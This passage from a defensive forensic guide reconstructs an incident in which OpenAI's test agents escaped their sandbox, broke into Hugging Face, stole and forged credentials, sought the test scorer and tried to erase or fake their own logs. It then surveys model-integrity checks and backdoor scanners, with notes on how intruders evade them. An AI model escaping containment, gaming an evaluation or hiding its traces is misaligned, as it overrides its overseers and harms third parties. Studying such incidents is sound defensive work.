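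For the dosing assistant, the operator could remove the affected replica from the router's list, so that nurses stop getting its answers, and block its outbound connections while leaving it switched on. The operator can then copy the replica's memory and save its containers. It should also send the logs to a separate account, record a hash of each copy, and turn off scheduled deletion. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) also advises companies to preserve AI-related evidence, which on a model server would include request records, system prompts and adapters.

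### When to cut the intruder off

Defenders sometimes have reason to watch an intruder before acting. Someone who has spent more than a year in a network, as some attackers using BRICKSTORM did, probably has several ways back in. Closing one warns the intruder, who can switch to another that defenders haven't found. After a year, watching for two more days may add little harm and could reveal the other ways in.

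This reasoning fails against a fast intruder. According to OpenAI, its agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC on 11 July and had extracted a key to Hugging Face's internal network by 20:18. If a team had decided to watch for one evening before acting, the key would have been stolen in that time.

Watching an intruder is safer if the intruder can only read files, the operator has capped outbound traffic, and somebody is on duty all night. Watching never justifies leaving a machine in service if the intruder can change its answers. The operator can stop routing requests to the machine and keep watching it, though the sudden lack of requests may alert the intruder.

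When the operator does act, it has to close every route at about the same time. On 13 July, for example, agents stole the key that OpenAI's internal store of software packages used to sign administrators' login tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material and token-forging code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and they made themselves a new administrator token. They did not need a hidden program on the server. Revoking every known token would not have stopped them, because they could make more, so in such a case the operator has to replace the signing key.

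### Rebuilding the timeline at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws, when the agents escaped their test environment through flaws in the package store. They took over a publicly accessible application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base to enter Hugging Face through machines that process datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of these machines, gained full control of at least one production machine, gained administrator access to a cluster and copied four private code repositories.

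Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. It doesn't give the time of the first alert. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the agents had been inside for about three days when the intrusion was discovered, and that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change suggests that an earlier alert may have waited until Monday.

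Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* is an interactive replay of the attack. It contains 17,613 actions, starting at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Investigators grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up remote control |
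| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through the cluster manager and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing a way back in, cleaning up |

The total number of actions covers more than what happened inside Hugging Face, although it is often quoted as a measure of that. OpenAI dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face machine to 04:38 on 11 July. The 4,914 actions of the first two days, 28% of the total, came before then.

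Hugging Face could include the earlier stage because, as SC Media explains, it used agent logs recovered from the outside base as well as its own logs. Having both also lets investigators compare the commands the agent sent with the platform's record of what the machine did in response.

To merge such logs, investigators must convert every time to one time zone and correct for clocks that disagree. In a constructed example, the outside base records a command at 16:08:40 and the platform records its effect at 16:07:10. An effect can't come before its cause, so the clocks must differ by at least 90 seconds. Investigators can measure the difference using several events that appear in both logs, then shift every entry in one log by that amount. Without this step, they might blame the effect on an earlier, harmless command.

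Hugging Face had language-model agents analyse the full log. The agents reconstructed the sequence of events, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real effects from decoy activity. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face did this work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), because safety filters on commercial models had blocked the attack data. It ran the model on its own machines, so the credentials in the logs never went to another company. The disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis. An operator who uses a language model this way should have it link every entry in the timeline to the log line behind it, so that a person can check it.

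### Separating real effects from decoys

The disclosure also doesn't explain how the analysis recognised decoys. A sound method is to look for each command's effect in a record the intruder didn't write. If the secret store's log shows that it refused an intruder's attempt to read a secret, the attempt is evidence of the intruder's aims, but the secret is probably safe. OpenAI's account includes examples of several outcomes.

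| What the agents did | Did it work? | Effect that investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to read a cluster's secrets with one machine's credential | No, the cluster refused | None |
| Replaced a trusted container image in OpenAI's package store | Yes | No evidence that any other job ran it |
| Changed a private Hugging Face code repository | Yes, and an automatic workflow contacted an outside address | Nobody merged or released the change |
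| Downloaded a private 731 MB benchmark file | Yes | The data left Hugging Face |

Investigators also have to check the list for omissions. For each credential on it, they should search for every use since the intruder could first have had it, including uses on machines not yet under investigation. If a use matches neither normal work nor an entry in the timeline, the timeline is incomplete. The researchers at SC Media found a database credential with no expiry date among the agents' files. Anyone with such a credential can return months later unless its owner has changed it.

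### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face could tell from its logs that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose it was. It announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Willison (2026) dates the contact to 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on an OpenAI conference talk.

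On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package store, and staff traced it to ExploitGym. They also identified an outside storage account where the agents had kept files. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

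The shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because SC Media found that the agents had left live credentials in public repositories, where an unrelated intruder could have picked them up. The name of OpenAI's server is much harder to explain by coincidence. The two companies could probably have made the connection days earlier if they had compared such details when they first spoke, but OpenAI then had no reason to suspect its own agents of this attack.

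### What the other accounts add

The first account of a breach is often wrong in some details. Hugging Face initially said that a malicious dataset had run code in two ways. As Elastic notes, the timeline of 27 July clarified that the first method disclosed local files and only the second ran code. The difference affects what investigators look for, because reading a file leaves different traces from running a command.

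Hugging Face also couldn't tell from its logs how many agents had taken part. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

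From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and thought its site might hold the solutions, according to a summary reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. The transcripts are better evidence of motive, because server logs show which files an intruder read but seldom why. The motive affects which files investigators would check first, since an intruder looking for answers would concentrate on datasets, while one studying a scorer would be more interested in source code.

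Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had also researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and had working methods to fake the record of a tool call. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a reconstruction from public evidence, also reports attempts to remove traces. Investigators therefore had good reason not to rely on the agents' logs alone.

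The researchers at SC Media had a different kind of evidence, because the agents had stored tools and stolen files in public repositories on Hugging Face. The researchers listed 544 objects in two of these repositories and retrieved 510, including programs, command output, copied configuration files and four separate systems for controlling machines remotely. Investigators who have a program can read it to find out what it did, whereas those with only server logs would have to infer this.

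The files show that the agents' tools did much more than a search for test answers required. Some listed everything in a cloud account or read stored copies of disks. The researchers could not explain one change to a container image. Their sample is narrow, though, because the uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of an attack that lasted roughly 108 hours, and other activity in those hours did not pass through the two repositories.

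Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts seem to conflict over which customer data was accessed. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that Hugging Face said the only customer content accessed was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. OpenAI later reported that agents had downloaded a private file belonging to another benchmark, CyberGym, from a user's account. Both statements may refer to the same material, because OpenAI also describes CyberGym challenges inside its ExploitGym tests. A shared list of files and hashes would show whether they do.

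### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the attack. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package store and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

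The package store failed on 4 July under load from the agents. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the store offline, kept its storage for analysis and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt store running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

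The responders followed good forensic practice by keeping the old storage before rebuilding, but they treated the store as the problem and let the same kind of agents resume work beside it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time. It also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, so it does not independently verify this part of the account.

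The earliest event in OpenAI's reconstruction is a file that agents wrote to the package store on 20 April, 90 days before the alert on 19 July. If the logs had gone back only 30 days, investigators would have missed the first messages between agents and the first time agents reached the internet through the store.

### What "no evidence of tampering" can mean

A developer who had downloaded a model from Hugging Face that week would want to know whether the agents had altered it. On 16 July, the company said it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications it hosts). It also said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

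The second statement is stronger because it implies that someone checked the files and they passed. The first would be true even after a brief search, and it leaves out private models. The disclosure doesn't say how Hugging Face made either check, how many files it examined or what it compared them with. Hugging Face was still assessing the effects on partners and customers when it published both statements.

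How reassuring such a finding is depends on how likely the check was to detect tampering. Let π be the probability of tampering before the check and d the chance that the check would detect it. If the check never mistakes a clean file for an altered one, the probability of tampering after it finds nothing is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

In a hypothetical example, investigators start with a 10% probability (π) that the model was tampered with. If a thorough check with a 95% chance of detecting tampering (d) finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If a superficial check with a 30% chance finds nothing, it falls only to about 7%. In either case, the investigators could truthfully report that they found no evidence of tampering.

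OpenAI reports that on 10 July the agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials with write permission, and that they later changed a private source repository. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised release does not prove there was no write access.

A stolen credential also makes tampering on a hosting platform hard to recognise, because owners often update their models and a change made with an owner's credential looks like a routine update. A convincing check would compare each file's hash with one recorded before 9 July and stored where the intruder couldn't reach it. The platform would then ask owners to confirm any changes since, starting with the accounts whose credentials the agents had held. Hugging Face advised users to review recent activity on their accounts, which leaves part of this check to them.

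A developer can check a public model without Hugging Face's help. If the file has the same hash as a copy that someone downloaded before the attack, it hasn't changed. If the hashes differ, the developer can look up the change in the repository's history and ask the owner about it.

The finding is probably correct. Neither the later accounts from OpenAI and METR nor the recovered files suggest that a public model was altered, and altering one would not obviously have helped the agents with their test. But these investigators were mostly looking for other things. The container image that SC Media's researchers could not explain also leaves some doubt, although it may be unrelated to the images that Hugging Face verified.

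### Whether ordinary logs are enough

Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a guide for lawyers republished in November, warns that the records investigators usually rely on are of little use if the compromised AI system never produced trustworthy evidence. As worded, that claim is almost true by definition. The article argues more broadly that conventional methods work poorly or not at all when someone manipulates a model, poisons its training data or steals it.

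In the Hugging Face breach, ordinary records were enough to establish how the agents got in, what they did next and which credentials they took. Comparing those records with OpenAI's identified the source. Although the agents were a new kind of intruder, they relied on flawed software, stolen credentials and excessive permissions, all of which leave familiar traces. Nobody has reported a changed model, so we can't tell from this case whether logs would have revealed one. The main question that couldn't be answered from the logs was the agents' motive, which was found in their transcripts.

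The lawyers' claim is strongest for poisoned training data. The operator may have approved a model that was already faulty, in which case its hash will match the approved version and the server's logs will contain no trace of an intruder. If anyone kept the access records for the training data long enough, those records might still show who supplied the bad examples, but they can't show what the model learned.

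If an intruder replaces a weight file or edits a system prompt on the server, the storage system and configuration history can show the tampering, provided the operator records changes and keeps the records out of the intruder's reach. The article's claim that a compromised model produces no clean log entry showing tampering is therefore much weaker in these cases. For theft through the public interface, the gateway's logs contain the queries, although investigators may struggle to distinguish them from heavy legitimate use.

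The article's point about contracts is more persuasive. An AI supplier's contract may not cover cooperation in a forensic investigation, so the company that sells the dosing assistant could have no right to see the decisive logs, even though they exist.

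## Checking whether the server still runs the approved model

If the decisive logs are missing, or an intruder could have edited them, investigators can still examine the model. An operator can inspect the files and the running machine, but the company that sells the dosing assistant may only be able to send the model questions through the public interface, unless the operator agrees to help.

### Hashes and signatures

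The simplest check is to hash every file the replica loads and compare the results with a list of approved hashes. Investigators should do this on a separate machine, using a copy of the disk and a list the intruder couldn't have edited. If every hash matches, the stored files are the approved ones. A mismatch means only that something changed, which could be a harmless conversion to another file format.

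A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a signing scheme for whole model folders. The signer's software hashes each file, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, then hash the files again and compare the new hashes with those in the manifest. Signing the whole folder is safer than signing the weights alone, because the folder often contains the chat template and other settings.

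The operator also needs evidence that the signing key belongs to the developer. The developer can publish its public key or use a certificate from an authority that the operator trusts. The scheme also works with Sigstore, a public signing service. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as a company email account or an automated build system. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties that identity to a key, and a public log records the signature. With Sigstore, the developer has no long-lived key for an intruder to steal. The operator still has to specify whose signature it expects, since a stranger can validly sign an altered model.

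A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing. If an intruder alters the weights the day before the build system signs the folder, the altered model will pass every later signature check.

Another gap is that operators often keep adapters and system prompts outside the model folder. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. A signature on Grok's weights would not have detected these changes. Operators should therefore sign the weights, adapters, chat template, system prompt and sampling settings together as one release.

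### Changes during compilation

Even a correctly signed model can behave differently once it runs. Many operators use a compiler to translate a model into faster code for a particular chip. The compiler merges and reorders calculations, which changes the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' outputs before and after compilation with three widely used compilers. On 100 random inputs per model, the outputs differed by less than a millionth and every final decision stayed the same.

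They then built models that exploit these tiny rounding differences. They split each model in two at an internal layer and made that layer magnify the differences, so that the second half received a very different input when the trigger was present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with official, unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time, while the model's decisions on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

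This attack requires the attacker to supply the original model, so an intruder who arrives later can't carry it out just by running the compiler. It is a risk mainly for operators who test a model and then compile it. They should test the compiled version as well, and record its hash for each type of hardware.

Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and, in 31 of them, found inputs for which compilation changed the model's decision. They found these inputs by looking for cases where the model's top two choices were almost tied. They call them natural triggers, though there is no sign that anyone planted them.

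### Attestation by the hardware

Hashing stored files can't detect changes an intruder makes to the weights in memory after the replica has loaded them. Attestation comes closer to checking the running model, because the hardware signs a statement about the software and files it has loaded.

Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. A confidential GPU extends this protection to work done on the GPU. To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number so that it can't reuse an old report. The processor and the GPU each return a report that contains this number and hashes of the software they started with. They sign the reports with keys that trace back to the manufacturer, and the verifier compares the hashes with approved values.

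The GPU's report normally covers its firmware and security settings, not the model's weights. To attest the model, the protected software has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the processor's report. The verifier can trust that hash only if the report also shows that approved software computed it. The same software would also have to hash the adapters and the system prompt.

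Attestation has several weaknesses:

- The report describes what the machine loaded. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the approved serving program and changes the weights in memory, the report may still look correct.
- Someone who extracts a signing key from a chip can forge reports. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases with physical access to the machine.
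- A dishonest router can send the verifier to an attested replica and the nurse to another one. To prevent this, the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area and use a key named in the report.

Protected memory was once too small and slow for large models. *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) describes Fides, a system that works around this by running a much smaller model in protected memory and comparing its output with the main model's. Fides detected up to 98% of attacks in tests on image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Two language models can word the same correct answer differently, so the method would be harder to apply to a dosing assistant.

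### Recovering the model from memory

If the machine has no attestation that investigators trust, they can look for the model in a memory image. *AI Psychiatry*, a paper from the 2024 USENIX Security conference, describes how to do this. A memory image has no labels to show where the weights begin, so the method first searches main memory for the Python objects that describe the model. It follows their references to lower-level data structures and from there to the weights, which may be in GPU memory. It then rebuilds the model on another machine, where investigators can test it.

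The work was aimed at models that keep learning after deployment and so no longer match any stored file. The same approach would also work if an intruder had changed the weights only in memory. Investigators could compare each recovered block of weights with the approved file, after allowing for any conversion the server makes when it loads the model. In a hypothetical case, a language model spread over eight 80 GB GPUs would require a 640 GB memory image. Investigators would have to pause the replica while copying its memory, or the contents might change midway.

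### Testing through the public interface

A customer can't do any of this without the operator's help, but can compare the server's answers with those from a trusted source. The trusted answers might come from the published weights of an open model, or from the same server before the suspected break-in. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

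The customer sends the same prompts to both sources several times, with the sampling randomness switched on, and collects two groups of answers. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart the two groups are:

MMD = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

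In a hypothetical example, two answers from the same group share 12 tokens on average, and two answers from different groups share 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both groups came from the same model, the two averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

To test whether chance could explain an MMD of 6, the customer mixes the answers, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. The customer repeats this 1,000 times. If only 4 of the 1,000 random divisions give an MMD of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.004, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

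Gao and colleagues tested the method with 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. They set it to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median power, the chance that it detects a real change, was 77.4% for models with quantisation (weights stored at lower precision to save memory) or hidden watermarks in their text. It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone. It detected a single pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

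In summer 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can send requests to a model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, and a few differed more than a different model's answers would have. The models and services have since changed, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Nothing in the results pointed to break-ins. Providers had ordinary reasons to modify a model, such as cutting costs, though only two of the nine had disclosed doing so. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded one of the providers, Together AI, whose endpoints passed.

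A later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that the test's power to detect quantisation in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. It also found large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software, which can cause false alarms. A customer should therefore take the trusted answers from the same service at an earlier date if possible, so that the software is more likely to match.

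The test also loses most of its power if an intruder has altered only one of ten replicas, because the router sends about nine tenths of the test prompts to unaltered copies. Since the MMD is a squared distance, it falls to a hundredth of what it would be if all ten were altered. An operator can avoid this by testing each replica separately.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. OpenRouter is a service that connects customers to many providers. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through it returned log-probabilities.

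The test sends the single letter "x" several times, asking for one token in reply each time. It averages the log-probability of each candidate token, then measures how far the averages have moved since an earlier date. As in Model Equality Testing, it calculates the p-value by randomly regrouping the responses.

In a comparison on slightly altered versions of five open models, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 and Model Equality Testing had 0.670. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

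The method was much less reliable for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA training changed the weights about as much as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. An intruder who wanted to change the dosing assistant's advice would probably have to train it harder than that, but this test may still miss an adapter attack.

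Many services don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the output tokens. It uses prompts for which the model's top two choices for the first token are almost tied. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but rounding differences make these prompts switch between two. The customer finds them by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those whose first token varies. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

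The new test reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next best method that used only output tokens reached 0.61. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. A server with fully deterministic output may have no prompts whose answers switch between runs, but any change in a repeated answer from such a server is a warning.

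A related test, *AgentProv* (2026), compares an AI agent's tool choices instead of its words. For the dosing assistant, a customer could test whether the model still calls the calculator as often as before.

All of these tests can miss a careful intruder, who can recognise the test prompts and send them to an untouched copy of the model. A customer who always sends the letter "x" makes the tests easy to recognise. Test prompts should look like normal traffic and arrive at irregular times.

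### Recomputing answers with the provider's help

A cooperating operator can supply evidence about individual answers. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server saves a compact fingerprint of its internal calculations as it writes. For every 32 tokens, it encodes the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer in 258 bytes. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The verifier later runs the recorded prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values.

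The verifier counts how many of the 128 values differ in size by roughly a factor of two or more, and rejects the answer if there are more than 38. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such mismatches. When the researchers secretly changed the prompt, for example by telling the model to praise tacos, there were at least 67 mismatches. TOPLOC also detected every swapped model and made no errors in these tests. However, the researchers chose the limits after seeing error figures from some of the same tests, so a new setting may produce errors.

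The overhead is low. With a 13-billion-parameter model, fingerprinting added 0.26 milliseconds per token, and each check took 81 milliseconds. In the constructed example of 5 million 250-token answers a day, the fingerprints would take up about 10 GB a day.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC has difficulty detecting slight fine-tuning, small prompt changes and 8-bit quantisation. It also can't prove that the model generated the answer. An intruder who controls the serving process could write "Give 440 mg", run that text through the approved model and save a valid fingerprint.

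*DiFR* addresses this problem by using the server's seed to check each token choice, as the method for detecting weight theft does. If the server and the approved model chose different tokens, the score is the gap between the two tokens' values after adding the seed's random numbers. More than 98% of tokens from an honest server match exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the key-value cache.

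A second version of the method compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. It needed 0.375 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B with near certainty, while TOPLOC needed 0.75. Like TOPLOC, this version can't show that the model chose the words.

Both methods need the model's weights, so a customer can use them independently only with open models. For those, a customer can check answers generated at temperature zero without knowing any seeds. But an intruder could serve the approved model at temperature zero and an altered one at every other setting.

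### Which checks catch which changes

The table applies when the trusted copy and the list of hashes are sound. "Probably" marks a judgement that none of the studies above tested directly.

| Change | Signed hashes or attestation | Model Equality Testing | Log-probabilities or near-tied prompts | TOPLOC or DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped weights | Yes, if they cover the files in use | Usually, less reliably for closely related models | Yes, in most cases | Yes |
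| Light fine-tuning | Yes, if they cover the files in use | Sometimes | Often, but LoRA is hard to detect | TOPLOC may miss it |
| New system prompt | Only if they cover the prompt | Probably, if it affects the test answers | Probably, if it affects the first token | TOPLOC caught large changes |
| Quantisation | Yes for a new file; no if the server converts the weights after the check | Results conflict | Probably | DiFR does; TOPLOC is weak at 8 bits |
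| Rare trigger | Only if someone planted it after approval | No, unless a test prompt contains it | Perhaps, through side effects on other answers | Probably, if the sample includes a triggered answer |

No check in the table will find a backdoor that was already in the model when the operator approved it, because the trusted copy has it too. To find that kind of backdoor, investigators have to search the model for planted behaviour.

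A positive result doesn't identify the cause. In their 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. The test couldn't distinguish that announced update from a secret replacement. In the 2025 study, the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, but two didn't reply and the other two wouldn't give details.

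An operator can check its deployment records for an update made around the time of the change. Finding one doesn't rule out a breach, because an intruder may have waited for an update. The operator should install the same update on a clean machine, using the signed files, and repeat the test there. If the clean machine's results shift in the same way, the update is probably the cause. Otherwise, the operator should isolate the affected replica and save its memory before restarting it.

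## Searching a suspect model for planted behaviour

If the weights on a replica don't match the approved file, or nobody kept an approved file, the model may contain a backdoor even if it passes every ordinary test. In this section's constructed example, a dosing assistant doubles the dose when the prompt mentions ward 9B, which the investigators have never heard of, and otherwise gives correct doses.

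Asking the model more questions is unlikely to help. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probability that 1,000 random prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%

Investigators would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of triggering the planted behaviour. They would also have to know the right dose for each prompt to notice a wrong answer.

The real odds may be somewhat better, because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, while other models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute trigger words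 worked and that their position in the prompt made little difference. If such variants raised the share of triggering prompts to one in 10,000, 1,000 random prompts would still have only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Comparing the model with a clean copy

Investigators who have a clean copy can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. The result shows which layers changed and by how much, but not what the changes do, because individual weights don't correspond to concepts such as a ward or a dose. The next step is to run both models on the same prompts and compare their answers and their activations, the values their layers compute while producing an answer. The prompts that produce the largest differences deserve a closer look.

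An attacker can try to defeat this comparison by training the backdoored model to match the original whenever the trigger is absent. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backdoors survive such training, as part of a study of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, a backdoor that made answers hostile still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts and appeared on only 3% of others. A backdoor that switched off refusals mostly failed to take hold, and the same training badly damaged an 8-billion-parameter model.

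General tests can also give a hint of planted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues' backdoors changed scores on three common benchmarks by only a few points, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. The researchers measured these changes against a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Someone auditing another developer's model rarely has such a model for comparison.

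Without a clean copy of the model, investigators can compare its weights with those of a collection of other models and look for statistical oddities. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, tested this approach in a series of competitions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is fast and works best on small models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

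### Searching for the trigger or the answer

Trigger inversion works backward from a bad answer, searching for a piece of text that produces that answer when added to many different prompts. Reese and colleagues call this "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitions, although it takes far more computing than weight analysis.

The method suits image classifiers better than language models. A classifier has a short list of possible answers to try, and the software can adjust a pixel slightly to see whether the output moves closer to the answer being tested. A language model can answer with any sentence, and words can't be adjusted by small amounts. The search also has to exclude words that influence an answer for good reason. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model classify a text as positive without any backdoor.

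Hughes and colleagues tried three search methods of this kind, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model drop its restrictions whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The researchers had more success with a simpler method, in which they tested about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

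But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so their result shows that a ranking can often recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. The look-up also takes about 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every pair of tokens would take 24,000 times as many. False leads were common in some models. In one, 97% of random tokens made the model label a harmful request as safe. The researchers removed most false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers by also measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the input and the weights behind the normal behaviour.

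*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, training links each word of that sentence to the next, and the link persists when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds the same token to 20 harmless prompts and checks what the model would write next. If the token is the first of a planted sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt was, whereas after most other tokens the continuation depends on the prompt. BAIT repeats this test for every token in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it tries 32,000 starting tokens rather than about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token sentences.

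In one test, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. A program that always chose the more likely word produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. When the choice is uncertain, BAIT looks one word further. The most likely next word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have". It then averages the probabilities of the words in each sentence and flags the model if any sentence's average is above 0.9.

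Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, and their published rates work out to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. A scan took 13 minutes on average for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and up to 95 minutes for larger ones. BAIT needs next-token probabilities but not the model's weights. It also worked on three poisoned OpenAI models whose interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The researchers got a poisoned model past BAIT only by altering 40% of its training examples, and the quality of its ordinary answers fell by about a third.

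BAIT's main limitation is that it relies on the backdoor always producing the same answer. The backdoor for ward 9B produces a different dose for each child, so BAIT would probably miss it.

### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that exploits this in four steps:

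1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 combinations of sampling settings. The model often writes out something close to its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
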